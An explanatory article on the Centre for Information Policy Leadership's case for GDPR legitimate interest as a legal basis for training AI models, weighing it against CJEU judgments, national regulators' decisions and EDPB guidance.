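# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership on legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training

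## What CIPL is and what the GDPR requires

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a privacy and data policy think tank within the law firm Hunton. It publishes advice on how organisations should apply data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects, stores or otherwise uses information about identifiable people needs one of six legal bases. CIPL has long argued that one of these, legitimate interest, often suits modern uses of data better than consent does, and it now applies that argument to training AI models. How far the GDPR supports this argument depends on the regulation's wording and on how the EU's highest court interprets it.

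### Funding and working method

In 2017 the law firm, then called Hunton & Williams, and more than 50 member companies paid for CIPL's work, according to a note in CIPL's *Recommendations for Implementing Transparency, Consent and Legitimate Interest under the GDPR* (2017). By December 2025 CIPL had more than 85 members, which it describes as leaders in key sectors of the world economy. CIPL's *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) also lists funding from consulting and advisory projects for other private and public bodies. CIPL's description of its mission has changed slightly too. In 2017 it aimed at best practices "to ensure effective privacy protections" as well as responsible use of information, while in 2025 it wrote of "the responsible and beneficial use of data" and did not mention privacy protections. Two footnotes are weak evidence that CIPL's priorities changed,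 though the later wording is consistent with its later work.

Both papers carry a disclaimer that readers should not take them to represent the views of any individual member company or of the firm, and the 2025 paper adds that it is not legal advice. The disclaimer does not establish how much members shape what CIPL writes. Company staff openly shaped the 2025 paper, which distils discussions in the "DPO Forum @CIPL", a group of data protection officers from leading companies that CIPL convened. These officers oversee their organisations' compliance with the GDPR and know at first hand how companies make these assessments. Their employers would also gain from a generous reading of the law, which is a good reason to check CIPL's legal claims against the statute and the case law, though it does not show that any of them is wrong.

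CIPL usually brings companies and officials together and then publishes papers. In March 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, it launched a multiyear project on the new regulation. The project was meant as a forum for industry, national data protection authorities, the European Commission, ministries and academics, and it used workshops, webinars, white papers and written comments on regulators' guidelines. For the 2017 recommendations, CIPL held a workshop in Madrid on 7 March and published the white paper, the fifth in its series, on 19 May. The paper was input for the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced.

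### Why training a model needs a legal basis

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Its definition of processing is also broad and includes collection, storage, retrieval and use. A developer who collects text only for its language patterns still processes personal data if the text contains names, opinions or life stories that relate to identifiable people. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must have a legal basis for processing it.

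Personal data reach a training set by two main routes. An organisation may use first-party data, which it has collected from its own users, customers or staff, such as support chats or posts on its platform. It may also use third-party data, which it obtains elsewhere, often by web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its guidance to national authorities on AI models, points out that news sites, social media, forums and personal websites may all contain personal data. The GDPR applies to personal data even when they are public, and only data that no longer relate to an identifiable person fall outside it.

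Article 6(1), in the text that the European Union adopted, lists the six legal bases:

- consent, where the person has agreed to the processing for one or more specific purposes;
- contract, where the processing is necessary to perform a contract with that person, or to take steps the person has asked for beforehand;
- legal obligation, where the controller must process the data to comply with the law;
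- vital interests, where the processing is necessary to protect someone's life or similarly basic interests;
- public task, where the controller acts in the public interest or exercises official authority;
- legitimate interest, the subject of the rest of this section.

For most AI training, CIPL expects the choice to be between consent, contract and legitimate interest, because the other three legal bases apply only in narrow or clearly defined circumstances. For example, a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering might rely on legal obligation to train a detection model, but few developers are legally required to build a chatbot.

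Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A company can ask its own customers for consent, but a developer who has scraped millions of pages usually cannot reach the people described in them. The contract basis requires an agreement with the individual whose data the controller uses, which also rules out most scraped material. The training must also be necessary to deliver what the contract promises. CIPL suggests that a home security service might qualify if it retrains its camera model on subscribers' footage to reduce false alerts.

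Legitimate interest is therefore often the only legal basis left to consider, especially for scraped data, but the processing must still meet its conditions. The list of bases in Article 6 is exhaustive, so processing that doesn't meet the conditions of any of them is unlawful.

### The three tests of Article 6(1)(f)

Article 6(1)(f) permits processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or of a third party, unless the "interests or fundamental rights and freedoms of the data subject" override them. The data subject is the person the data is about, and the provision requires particular care when that person is a child. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

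The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this sentence as setting three conditions, all of which must be met for the basis to apply. The controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest (the purpose test). The processing must be necessary for that interest (the necessity test). The interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence over it (the balancing test). Practitioners call the controller's written record of these tests a legitimate interest assessment. The GDPR does not use that term, but Article 5(2) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and they ordinarily do so with a written assessment.

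An online shop that wants to train a model to recognise orders placed with stolen cards can meet the purpose test with little difficulty. Recital 47, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but covers only data "strictly necessary" for it, according to the text reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. The EDPB also gives developing a fraud detection system as an example of an interest that may qualify. The shop still has to show that its interest is lawful, real and clearly stated, and "improving our services with AI" would be too vague.

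Necessity takes more work to establish, because the shop must ask whether it could catch the same fraud with less personal data. Order values, times and mismatches between billing and delivery addresses probably help the model, but customers' names probably do not, so the shop can replace them with codes. Using messages to customer service would be hard to justify. If fully anonymous records would produce an equally good detector, the assessment ends there, because using personal data is then unnecessary, however worthy the aim.

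In the balancing test, the shop weighs its interest in avoiding losses, and its customers' interest in not paying for them, against the effects on the people in the data. Most people who pay by card expect some check for fraud, but the model may block an honest customer's order, perhaps repeatedly. Human review of refusals and short storage periods would reduce that harm, and the shop would then have a good case. Its case would be much weaker if it later sold its fraud scores to insurers, because customers would hardly expect that and the consequences for them could be far more serious.

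### How the EU Court of Justice reads the tests

Two judgments set the limits within which a controller can argue. Neither concerned AI training, so both apply to it by analogy.

The CJEU decided *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21) in July 2023. The case began with a 2019 order by the German competition authority. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundeskartellamt*, the authority objected that Meta collected data about people's activity outside Facebook and merged them for personalised advertising without users' consent. The CJEU held that the bases which allow processing without consent "must be interpreted restrictively". It tied the necessity test to data minimisation, the principle that a controller may use only the data its purpose requires. It set a stricter test for contract, under which the processing must be "objectively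 indispensable" to the core of the agreement. CIPL cites this standard as a reason why contract will seldom support AI training.

CIPL and the EDPB both stress that the GDPR sets up no hierarchy among its six legal bases. This is in slight tension with the narrow reading that a court will give to the conditions for the five bases other than consent. The two are compatible, because a controller still need not try consent before turning to another basis.

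The second case reached the Court before the Meta judgment, and the Court suspended it until that judgment was given. In 2018 the Royal Dutch Lawn Tennis Association had sold its members' data to two sponsors. A sports retailer received names and addresses for a leaflet. The country's largest gambling provider received those details plus dates of birth, telephone numbers and email addresses for a telephone campaign. The members had not consented, and some complained. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association €525,000. The authority argued that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it, while the association argued that any interest is legitimate unless it breaks the law.

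The CJEU agreed with the association on that point in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), case C-621/22. It held that a wide range of interests can be legitimate, including a purely commercial one, provided that it is lawful. Li (2024), in *Latest Updates on The Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing Personal Data*, described a "positive spirit" among companies across the EU in response to the ruling. The ruling removes one possible objection for AI developers, since the wish to build and sell a product can count as a legitimate interest.

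The association won the argument about what counts as an interest, but it could still lose the case on the other requirements. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and it fails that test if the controller could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. The CJEU suggested that the association could instead have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their data passed on. The Amsterdam court, which had referred the case, was to consider in the balancing test whether people who join a tennis club would expect their details to be sold to sponsors, and whether contact with a gambling company might expose some of them to addiction.

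The suggestion that the association should have asked first matters for training on first-party data. A platform that wants to train a model on its users' posts can also ask them, so it will have to explain why asking would not serve its purpose equally well. It might argue that refusals would leave gaps in the data and make the model less accurate, but the judgment suggests that it needs evidence for this. A developer using scraped pages can more easily show that asking is impracticable. The developer's difficulty comes at the balancing stage, where the Court looks at people's reasonable expectations, the scale of the processing and its impact on them.

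### The right to object and sensitive data

Article 21 gives people a right to object when a controller uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest, a right that people who gave consent do not have or need. They may object at any time, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The controller must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. This is a higher bar than the one in Article 6(1)(f), where the controller weighs a legitimate interest against the interests of its users as a group. It must now show that its interest is compelling enough to override those of one particular user. While the controller considers the objection, the person can require it to do little more than store the data. If it has no overriding grounds, it must erase the data on request.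 People can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the controller must always stop.

The individual still has to do more under legitimate interest than under consent. Someone who has consented can withdraw without giving a reason, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. To object, a person has to find out about the processing and give reasons relating to their particular situation. Article 21 requires the controller to point out this right no later than its first communication with the person, but a developer who scrapes the web may never communicate with most of the people in its dataset. A developer can meet an objection before training by deleting records, but after training the records have already helped to form the model, and Article 21 contains no special rule for that situation.

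Article 9 prohibits processing sensitive data, which include data that reveal a person's political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The prohibition has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, certain medical and research purposes, and data that the person has "manifestly made public", but legitimate interest is not one of them. A controller that wants to train on sensitive data therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

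The prohibition on processing sensitive data severely restricts the use of large mixed datasets. In the Meta case, as the EDPB recalls, the CJEU held that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item to which no exception applies. A scrape of public forums will almost certainly contain many such items. The exception for data made public applies only if the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to everyone. It may cover a patient's own description of an illness on an open forum, but not a friend's post mentioning the same illness. CIPL accepts that legitimate interest alone is not a sufficient basis for using sensitive data in training, and suggests that legislators may need to change the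 law.

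## The 2017 recommendations on legitimate interest

When CIPL published its white paper in May 2017, companies had a year left to prepare for the GDPR, and many were still working out what the new rules required. CIPL's *GDPR Implementation Challenges* (2017) summarized feedback from companies in its project and described the preparation as complex and often resource-intensive. Regulators were still writing the guidance that CIPL hoped to influence.

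More than 140 people from companies, data protection authorities, governments, EU institutions and universities had attended the Madrid workshop two months earlier. In its notes, CIPL (2017) recorded that regulators most needed concrete examples from industry. Companies worried most that regulators would not accept the results of their balancing tests. They had some reason to worry, because the authorities stressed that even direct marketing, which the GDPR's preamble mentions as a possible legitimate interest, needs a balancing test in each case. In the white paper, CIPL addressed both concerns by arguing for trust in companies' assessments and including a long appendix of examples.

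### The accountability argument

CIPL recommends consent where an organisation can explain clearly what it will do with the data and people have a genuine choice. It argues that these conditions often do not hold, because many modern uses of data are too complex to explain properly and because constant requests cause "consent fatigue", which leads people to click through them. Someone who clicks "agree" to reach a web page has accepted a risk they have not assessed and probably could not assess.

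Under legitimate interest, the organisation itself must identify the risks and benefits, weigh them, and add safeguards against any unreasonable risk. CIPL considers organisations best placed to do this, which is plausible because they know their own systems and can change them. It concludes that legitimate interest may be the most accountable legal basis "in many contexts" and that nobody should treat it as a last resort.

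CIPL's criticism of consent is sound, but its comparison is too favourable to legitimate interest. The GDPR requires data minimisation, security and, for high-risk processing, a formal impact assessment, whatever the legal basis, so a company that relies on consent cannot simply leave the risks to its users. Legitimate interest adds a duty to weigh the company's interests against those of its users, but it also takes away users' power to refuse in advance. Whether people are better protected overall depends on how honestly the company weighs those interests.

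### What the recommendations would allow

One of several recommendations that matter for AI training was that controllers should count the interests of other companies, groups of individuals and society as a whole. CIPL gave scientific advancement, better health care and cybersecurity as examples. Regulators have since accepted a narrower version. *One-stop-shop Case Digest* (McIntyre, 2026), which the EDPB commissioned, reviews 62 decisions by national authorities in cross-border cases and five binding EDPB decisions. In one of the national decisions, the Bavarian authority considered the Worldcoin Foundation, which scans people's irises to build a global identity system. Worldcoin cited "universal access to the global economy for everyone", and the authority replied that a private operator cannot rely on a public interest of that kind. The Swedish authority was more receptive to the flight-tracking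 service Flightradar, which could point to specific users of its data in the aviation industry and the media. A controller therefore needs an identifiable beneficiary, and benefits to society can then strengthen its case.

CIPL also suggested that regulators could treat customary practices as reasonably expected. It said people should expect organisations to analyse customers' data to improve their products or develop new ones. This comes close to letting an industry's own practices determine what counts as reasonable. The Belgian authority rejected a similar argument from a social network that had uploaded its users' address books, including the details of people who had never joined. The network pointed out that WhatsApp, Gmail and LinkedIn did much the same, but the authority considered those companies' practices irrelevant.

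A Czech decision that McIntyre describes gives CIPL partial support. An anti-virus software maker had passed pseudonymised data on about 100 million users, including their browsing histories, to a sister company for analysis and sale. The authority accepted that an average user would know that companies compile statistics from customer data, but only to run or improve the anti-virus software. On this reasoning, a company can more easily defend using customers' data to improve a product they already use than to build a different one, a distinction CIPL did not make.

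CIPL argued that the public interest or other factors might justify a use even when people would not expect it. This is a fair reading of the law, since reasonable expectations are only one factor in the balancing test. But combined with the previous recommendation, it leaves those expectations with little force, because customary uses would count as expected and unusual ones could still be justified on other grounds.

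CIPL was similarly flexible about notices. It thought organisations should be able to describe their legitimate interests in general terms in a privacy policy, and that a detailed notice might defeat the purpose of fraud prevention or security. The Swedish authority found only a minor deficiency when a shop told customers that it might share their order details with "external resources" but was in fact sending them to a fraud prevention service. It reasoned that people who buy on credit can expect such a check. In other cases controllers have lost their legal basis because of vague wording, which McIntyre counts among their most common mistakes. When Meta defended publishing the contact details of children with business accounts on Instagram, the EDPB found the interests it cited too vague to assess.

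The weakest recommendation concerns sensitive data. CIPL acknowledged that legitimate interest does not cover such data, but proposed that pseudonymisation, which replaces names and similar identifiers with codes, could turn it into "ordinary" personal data, which legitimate interest does cover. The GDPR does not support this. A hospital record with a code in place of the patient's name still concerns someone's health, and the hospital that holds the key can still identify the patient. Pseudonymisation reduces the risk, which helps in the balancing test, but the controller still needs an exception under Article 9, as Korff (2024) stressed in comments to the EDPB.

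CIPL did call legitimate interest "no carte blanche" and said that controllers must carry out a new balancing test for each new or changed purpose. A company with years of customer support chats would need a new test before it trained a model on them. But in its chapter on consent, CIPL argued that any later use that can coexist with the original one is "compatible" with it, and that compatible uses need no new legal basis. Training a model does not stop a company from answering its customers, so on that view the company might only need to notify them. CIPL did not reconcile the two passages, and the first protects people much better.

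### The companies' examples

Before the Madrid workshop, CIPL asked the members of its GDPR project for cases in which legitimate interest was the right legal basis, or the only one available. Appendix II summarises their answers and adds seven longer case studies. CIPL sorted the examples into eight categories:

- fraud and crime prevention;
- compliance with foreign laws and official requests;
- industry watch lists and self-regulation;
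- information and network security;
- employment;
- general corporate operations;
- product development and enhancement;
- communications, marketing and market intelligence.

Fraud prevention and security were the most common uses across all industries.

The product development category includes an early form of the AI training case. CIPL lists voice recognition and translation tools, which depend on large amounts of data from direct customers "and other individuals" to create and improve the service. Those other individuals might include a guest whose voice a device picks up, or the sender of a letter that someone else pastes into a translator. They have no relationship with the company and may not know it holds their data. CIPL covers the example in a single line of a list and does not apply a balancing test to it.

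Seven years later, in a response to the EDPB, CIPL (2024) gave an example assessment for voice assistants. In the example, staff listen to a small fraction of customers' recordings and label them, and the company trains its model on the labelled recordings. CIPL recognised that customers might worry about employees hearing private details, such as a reminder of a doctor's appointment, and proposed letting customers opt out of the review and delete their recordings. The assessment still covers only customers, not other people whose voices the device may record.

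The 2017 case study on fraud describes a payment network that handles transactions between many banks and shops, so it can notice patterns that no single bank would see. When a payment looks suspicious, the network alerts the cardholder's bank in real time, and the bank can contact the customer or refuse the payment. EU payments law required member states to permit such processing. But CIPL explained that most anti-fraud work follows the standards of regulators and the industry rather than EU or national legislation, so the network usually cannot rely on legal obligation as its legal basis.

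The network's interest is to protect its system and its brand. Banks and merchants want to limit their losses, and cardholders want protection from fraud and expect their payments to be secure. Before introducing a new tool, the network checks whether a less invasive one would achieve the same purpose. It restricts access to the data, limits how long it keeps them, and uses pseudonymised or anonymous data where appropriate. It also documents the balancing test and, where appropriate, carries out a full impact assessment.

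Consent would fail here because fraudsters would refuse it. The network would lose the records it needs, and everyone else would be less safe. CIPL later added that asking for consent might also tip off criminals about how fraud is detected. The argument is convincing, but it depends on a special feature of fraud, which is that the people with most reason to refuse are the ones the system is meant to detect. A developer of voice recognition does not have this problem. If many customers refused, the developer might have too few recordings of some accents, but it could pay volunteers to record more.

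The fraud case also has a weakness as a model assessment. CIPL mentions "potential risks" to cardholders but names none, not even the risk that a false alarm will block an honest customer's payment. The aim of preventing fraud also doesn't prove that the processing is necessary. McIntyre reports a Spanish decision that a hotel did not need photographs of its guests to prevent fraud, because staff could check surnames and room numbers or ask for signatures.

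### The company as judge in its own case

The obvious objection to CIPL's argument is that the organisation that wants to use the data also decides whether its interest outweighs those of the people concerned. Ferretti (2014) raised this problem while the GDPR was still a draft, noting that leaving the balancing to controllers makes the law flexible but less certain, and may create a loophole. CIPL's claim that organisations are in the best position to judge is about their knowledge. It does not address the possibility that the company that knows most about a risk also has the most to gain from understating it.

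The examples CIPL gathered from its members cannot support its conclusion that organisations using legitimate interest "always" balance it against individuals' rights and apply safeguards. CIPL had asked companies that rely on this legal basis for cases in which it was appropriate, so it was unlikely to hear about careless assessments or projects dropped after the balancing test. The examples do show how widely companies used legitimate interest in 2017.

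Later evidence contradicts the word "always". In a Swedish case that McIntyre describes, an online media company cited legitimate interest in its cookie banner as its basis for profiling and using precise location data. When the authority asked, the company could not name the interest or show that it had done a balancing test. It had followed a software supplier's advice. *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (2025) found that commenters giving informal advice on the GDPR also suggested legitimate interest without considering a balancing test. Regulators' cases probably overrepresent bad practice, and forum posts reveal little about large companies with legal departments, so neither source shows how common the problem is.

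A company can also document its assessment carefully and still get the wrong result. In one of the seven case studies in Appendix II, CIPL's members defended targeted advertising, provided that people receive information and meaningful controls. Meta later set out its interests in behavioural advertising in detail, with sub-interests under each heading, but in 2023 the EDPB found the processing unnecessary because realistic, less intrusive alternatives existed. CIPL's members had judged targeted advertising, a central part of some companies' business, more favourably than regulators eventually did.

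CIPL answers the objection by pointing to documentation, review by regulators and the right to object. A written assessment does give an authority something to examine, and in 2017 CIPL also asked authorities to offer informal consultations while companies were still doing the analysis. This worked well in an Estonian case, where a ride-hailing company had let drivers rate passengers without an adequate legal basis. With the authority's input, the company revised its assessment, explained the ratings to passengers, let them challenge a rating and introduced human review of suspensions. The authority then accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis.

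Few assessments will receive that much attention. At the Madrid workshop, some authorities had told CIPL that they did not expect more staff, despite their additional duties under the GDPR. The 62 decisions that McIntyre examined span six and a half years, although they exclude purely national cases. The people affected cannot easily check the assessments themselves, because CIPL maintains that organisations need not give them copies. CIPL is right that the GDPR does not expressly require this, but an assessment that only the company and, occasionally, a regulator will read does little to reassure someone who doubts that the company weighed their interests fairly.

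The general notices that CIPL favours also make people less likely to find out about the processing and use their right to object. CIPL overstated that right in its 2017 summary of the GDPR by writing that people can object "without justification", which is true only of direct marketing. CIPL's safeguards therefore answer the criticism reasonably well where a regulator looks closely, but rather poorly where the outcome depends on individuals.

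### The 2021 paper

CIPL returned to the subject in July 2021 with *How the “Legitimate Interests” Ground for Processing Enables Responsible Data Use* (2021), which it wrote as input for the EDPB's planned guidelines. It now argued explicitly that legitimate interest suits new technologies and business models as well as routine operations. The paper contained 16 case studies and ten recommendations, according to *CIPL Publishes White Paper on How the Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing* (2021), a summary by CIPL's law firm, then called Hunton Andrews Kurth. CIPL asked regulators not to exclude any type of processing automatically and to credit companies for measures that reduce risk.

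Two of the recommendations weaken CIPL's reply to the objection that companies are left to judge themselves. CIPL asked regulators not to require companies to publish their balancing tests, and to confirm that the right to object "may be unsuitable in certain situations". Some exceptions to that right are sensible, since a fraudster should not be able to opt out of fraud detection, but each one removes a check on the company's own judgement.

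The EDPB issued its draft guidelines in October 2024. CIPL complained that they contained practically no positive examples of legitimate interest, and offered its own case study on training AI models.

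## The December 2025 paper on AI training

CIPL backed legitimate interest for AI development before it wrote a full paper on the subject. In its October 2024 *Response to CNIL Consultation on AI*, it agreed with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, that this legal basis suits AI development better than consent. In December 2024, CIPL published *Applying Data Protection Principles to Generative AI*, a discussion paper on how fairness, purpose specification, individual rights and other principles apply to generative models. The December 2025 paper deals only with legitimate interest but covers all kinds of AI, from narrow, single-task models to general-purpose ones.

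The paper resulted from a year of discussions between CIPL and data protection officers. It is a useful guide to how privacy staff at leading companies reason, but it is not evidence that their reasoning protects people. CIPL gives no figures on completed assessments, abandoned projects or effects on individuals, and the examples are short illustrations rather than documented cases.

### The case for legitimate interest and against consent

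CIPL gives five reasons for preferring legitimate interest, starting with the accountability argument it has made since 2017. Two others, that third parties' interests count under this legal basis and that people have a right to object, follow directly from the GDPR.

The remaining two reasons are weaker. CIPL describes legitimate interest as a mechanism for re-using data for compatible purposes, which matters because developers routinely retrain models. But choosing legitimate interest does not make a new purpose compatible. The GDPR sets out the compatibility test separately, in Article 6(4), and applies it equally to data first collected under a contract. Under that test, a company must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards.

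CIPL also values access to public web data because, it argues, diverse data make models more accurate and less biased. It offers no measurements, and a large scrape is not necessarily diverse. CIPL itself gives the example of a language model that may serve speakers of Hindi or smaller European languages badly because its training data are mostly English. It suggests seeking out data in more languages, which supports careful selection more than bulk scraping.

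The case against consent draws on CIPL's *The Limitations of Consent as a Legal Basis for Data Processing* (2024), written with the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee for lawmakers outside the EU. For AI training, the best-supported argument is that consent is impractical at such a large scale. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a draft, also treat consent as unlikely to work for scraped data. The argument does not work for companies that deal directly with their users. In one of CIPL's examples, an online retailer wants to train a virtual assistant on customers' messages and shows people a notice about this when they open an account. The retailer could ask for their consent at the same time.

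CIPL adds that refusals would leave gaps in the data and so bias the model. This is plausible. If older customers refused more often, for instance, a speech model would learn from fewer older voices. But CIPL cites no evidence on who refuses or how much accuracy suffers, and objections under legitimate interest leave the same kind of gaps. Legitimate interest produces a fuller dataset only if fewer people object than would have refused consent. If fewer do object, one likely reason is that many never hear about the training.

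Two further arguments against consent have a sound legal basis but also count against legitimate interest. The first is that consent may be invalid where one side has much more power, as in employment or education. But an employee who cannot freely refuse an employer may be just as reluctant to object to processing based on legitimate interest. CIPL also argues that AI training is too opaque for people to give informed consent, but people can hardly expect a use of their data that they cannot understand. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) gives the complexity of AI as one reason why reasonable expectations play a key role in the balancing test.

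Consent fatigue is familiar to anyone who has dismissed a cookie banner. CIPL only asserts the related claim that companies may stop looking after data once they have consent, and a company could become just as complacent after filing an assessment. CIPL is right that consent restricts re-use, but consent is meant to do so, because someone who agrees to one use has not agreed to others.

### The assessment step by step

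CIPL recommends that a company first define what it wants to train, at which stage of development and for what setting, and record where the data come from, what they contain, how much there is and who can see them. The company then considers each legal basis and notes why the ones it rejects do not fit. CIPL says the company can settle on legitimate interest only after completing the assessment, and should leave enough time to find another basis if the assessment fails. This is good advice, since a team that has already announced a launch date will find it hard to conclude that the assessment has failed.

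For the purpose test, CIPL wants evidence for every claimed benefit and concedes that broad claims will probably not pass. It also lists benefits ranging from fewer errors in content moderation to "economic growth and productivity". A company that copied the broader entries into its assessment would fail CIPL's own standard, so the list is better used as a guide to which benefits to look for.

The necessity test is harder, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also observed in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. CIPL suggests several less intrusive methods, including pseudonymisation, differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, and federated learning. In CIPL's example of federated learning, several hospitals train a cancer detection model on their own computers and share only encrypted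 updates to the model, so the pathology images never leave the hospitals.

In the balancing test, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Many companies turn these estimates into numerical scores, which helps them treat similar projects alike, although CIPL admits that numbers often capture risk poorly. The company also considers whether children or vulnerable people are affected and what an average person would expect. It then adds safeguards such as access limits, output filters, clear notices and a way to object. CIPL gives no example of a project that passes the first two tests and fails this one, but the EDPB does. In its example, a company that collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, with no extra measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest.

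The assessment continues after training. CIPL calls it a living document and recommends regular reviews, with more frequent ones for riskier systems, because some risks appear only once a system is in use. Reviews can lead to better filters or tighter access, but they come too late to keep someone's data out of a model the company has already trained.

### A case that fails the necessity test

CIPL's most useful example is a multinational manufacturer that wants to predict disruptions in its supply chain. The company plans to train its model on delivery times, patterns of delay and public credit ratings, along with the names and contact details of key employees at its suppliers. Its interest in running more efficiently and not running out of stock is lawful and specific enough to pass the purpose test.

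The processing could fail the necessity test because the model does not need the names of a supplier's staff to predict whether the supplier will deliver late. The manufacturer can replace "Maria Rossi at Rossi Components" with "supplier 417" and keep the promised and actual delivery dates and the credit rating. CIPL also considers communications metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, disproportionate to the purpose, and notes that aggregated delivery records are available.

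If deliveries are often late after an experienced contact leaves, as the manufacturer might argue, it could record that the contact had changed without recording the name. A supplier code would still be personal data if the supplier were a self-employed person whom the manufacturer could identify. But most suppliers are companies, and delivery records about companies are generally not personal data.

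The example is easy because the personal data sit in separate columns that the manufacturer can delete. In the text used to train a language model, names and life stories are part of the sentences. Some of the same reasoning still applies, and the EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, particularly where training does not depend on the actual details. It gives large language models as an example. This would not hide someone whose story is recognisable without a name. CIPL argues that synthetic or fully anonymous data may lack the variety and nuance that accurate models need, but it does not work through a necessity test for a language model, which is the most difficult case.

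### First-party and third-party data, narrow and general models

A company that uses first-party data can contact the people concerned, explain the training and offer them a choice. CIPL holds that an existing relationship does not prevent the company from relying on legitimate interest for a new purpose. Its best example is a generative model for a language in which other sources offer too little accurate text, so the company may need its own data to build the model. This supports the argument for necessity, but the company would still have to explain why it could not ask its users for permission, as the CJEU suggested the Dutch tennis association could have done.

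With third-party data, CIPL expects more work on the data themselves, such as filtering, quality checks and records of where each dataset came from.

The type of model also matters. A narrow model has a defined task, so a company can test its accuracy and work out which data it needs. CIPL thinks such models may not need large, indiscriminate datasets, while general-purpose models may need far more data, and more varied data. CIPL develops this point in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), a companion paper published on the same day. General-purpose models also face a wider range of attacks, including attempts to reconstruct their training data.

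General-purpose models also make the purpose test harder, because the developer may not yet know what people will use the model for. The EDPB recommends that the developer at least state its objective in developing the model, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use. Meeting this modest requirement gives the developer little to weigh against the risks in the balancing test.

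CIPL associates narrow models mainly with first-party data and general models with scraped data. A social network that trains a general-purpose chatbot on its users' posts is using first-party data for a general model. It can notify its users, but the posts also describe friends, relatives and strangers who may have no account. The company therefore needs the safeguards for both first-party and scraped data.

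### The disputed arguments

CIPL advises companies to record the "loss of opportunity" if training does not go ahead. For example, a payment service without fraud protection may be unfair to its customers. Companies that do this risk counting the same benefit twice. If a company already lists better speech recognition for people with regional accents as a benefit of training, it cannot also list the lack of that improvement as a separate harm of not training.

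The company also needs to compare training on customers' recordings with a realistic alternative. This is usually another speech recognition model, perhaps one trained on recordings from paid volunteers, rather than no speech recognition at all. Suppose that model misheard seven words in a hundred, and customers' recordings would reduce this to six. The lost opportunity is then one word in a hundred. In CIPL's defence, the EDPB accepts that benefits to individuals can count in the balancing test, and a record of what would be lost by not acting may stop a cautious legal department from rejecting a useful project by default. The assessment should include the loss, but only once and only as the difference from the best less intrusive alternative.

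On necessity, CIPL says that the CJEU's increasingly strict standard "may not be workable" for AI training, because a company may be unable to show what is less intrusive without first doing the processing. Taken literally, this would let a company process the data to find out whether it was allowed to. The EDPB expects the assessment before scraping begins. Developers can also learn much from small experiments, such as training one small model on a text and another on the same text with the names replaced, then comparing the results. The pilot would also need a legal basis, but it would affect far fewer people. Developers can test other sources of data too. The UK regulator's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* notes that there are ways to collect data other than web scraping.

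CIPL's complaint has some merit, since results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, points out that the EDPB admits controllers may not know what they have collected but does not always adjust its demands to match. But the standard is less rigid than CIPL implies. Under the EDPB's wording, a less intrusive method rules out the planned one only if it is equally effective, so a developer need not accept a clearly worse model. The EDPB also quotes a stricter version from 2008, in which an Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, wrote that an alternative need only "perform adequately". CIPL would have much more reason to worry if the Court applied that version to AI training.

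The dispute over notices concerns Article 14 GDPR. A controller that does not collect personal data directly from people must normally tell them, within a month at the latest, who it is, what it is doing with the data and where it got the data. Article 14(5)(b) lifts this duty where informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided that the controller protects their interests and makes the information public. CIPL expects developers who use third-party data to rely on this exception often. It accepts that there is no blanket exemption and asks regulators for practical examples.

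A notice on a developer's website informs only those who visit it, and people in a scraped dataset have no particular reason to do so, which weakens their right to object. The EDPB adds that controllers should not use the exception routinely outside archiving, research and statistics. Still, public notice may be the least bad option, because to write to everyone in the dataset, a developer would first have to identify them and find their addresses, which would intrude further on their privacy.

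The EDPB has since supplied examples of the kind CIPL requested. In one, a developer collects 20 years of posts from social media and forums, without direct identifiers and possibly concerning millions of people, so individual notice would be disproportionate. In the other, a developer takes two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and must inform each of them. The first example supports CIPL's position on large scrapes, but the public notice must still describe the sources as completely as possible. CIPL also suggests that people are more likely to reasonably expect the processing if information about it is published. The EDPB is more cautious and does not consider a passage in a privacy policy sufficient by itself.

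CIPL is least convincing on objections. It advises controllers to weigh each one against the wider benefits of the processing, such as improvements in safety, fairness or accessibility. The value of a whole model to society would almost always outweigh one person's objection. But society would still have the model without that person's data, and removing the data usually has almost no effect on the model, so the developer will rarely have compelling grounds to refuse, except in cases such as fraud detection.

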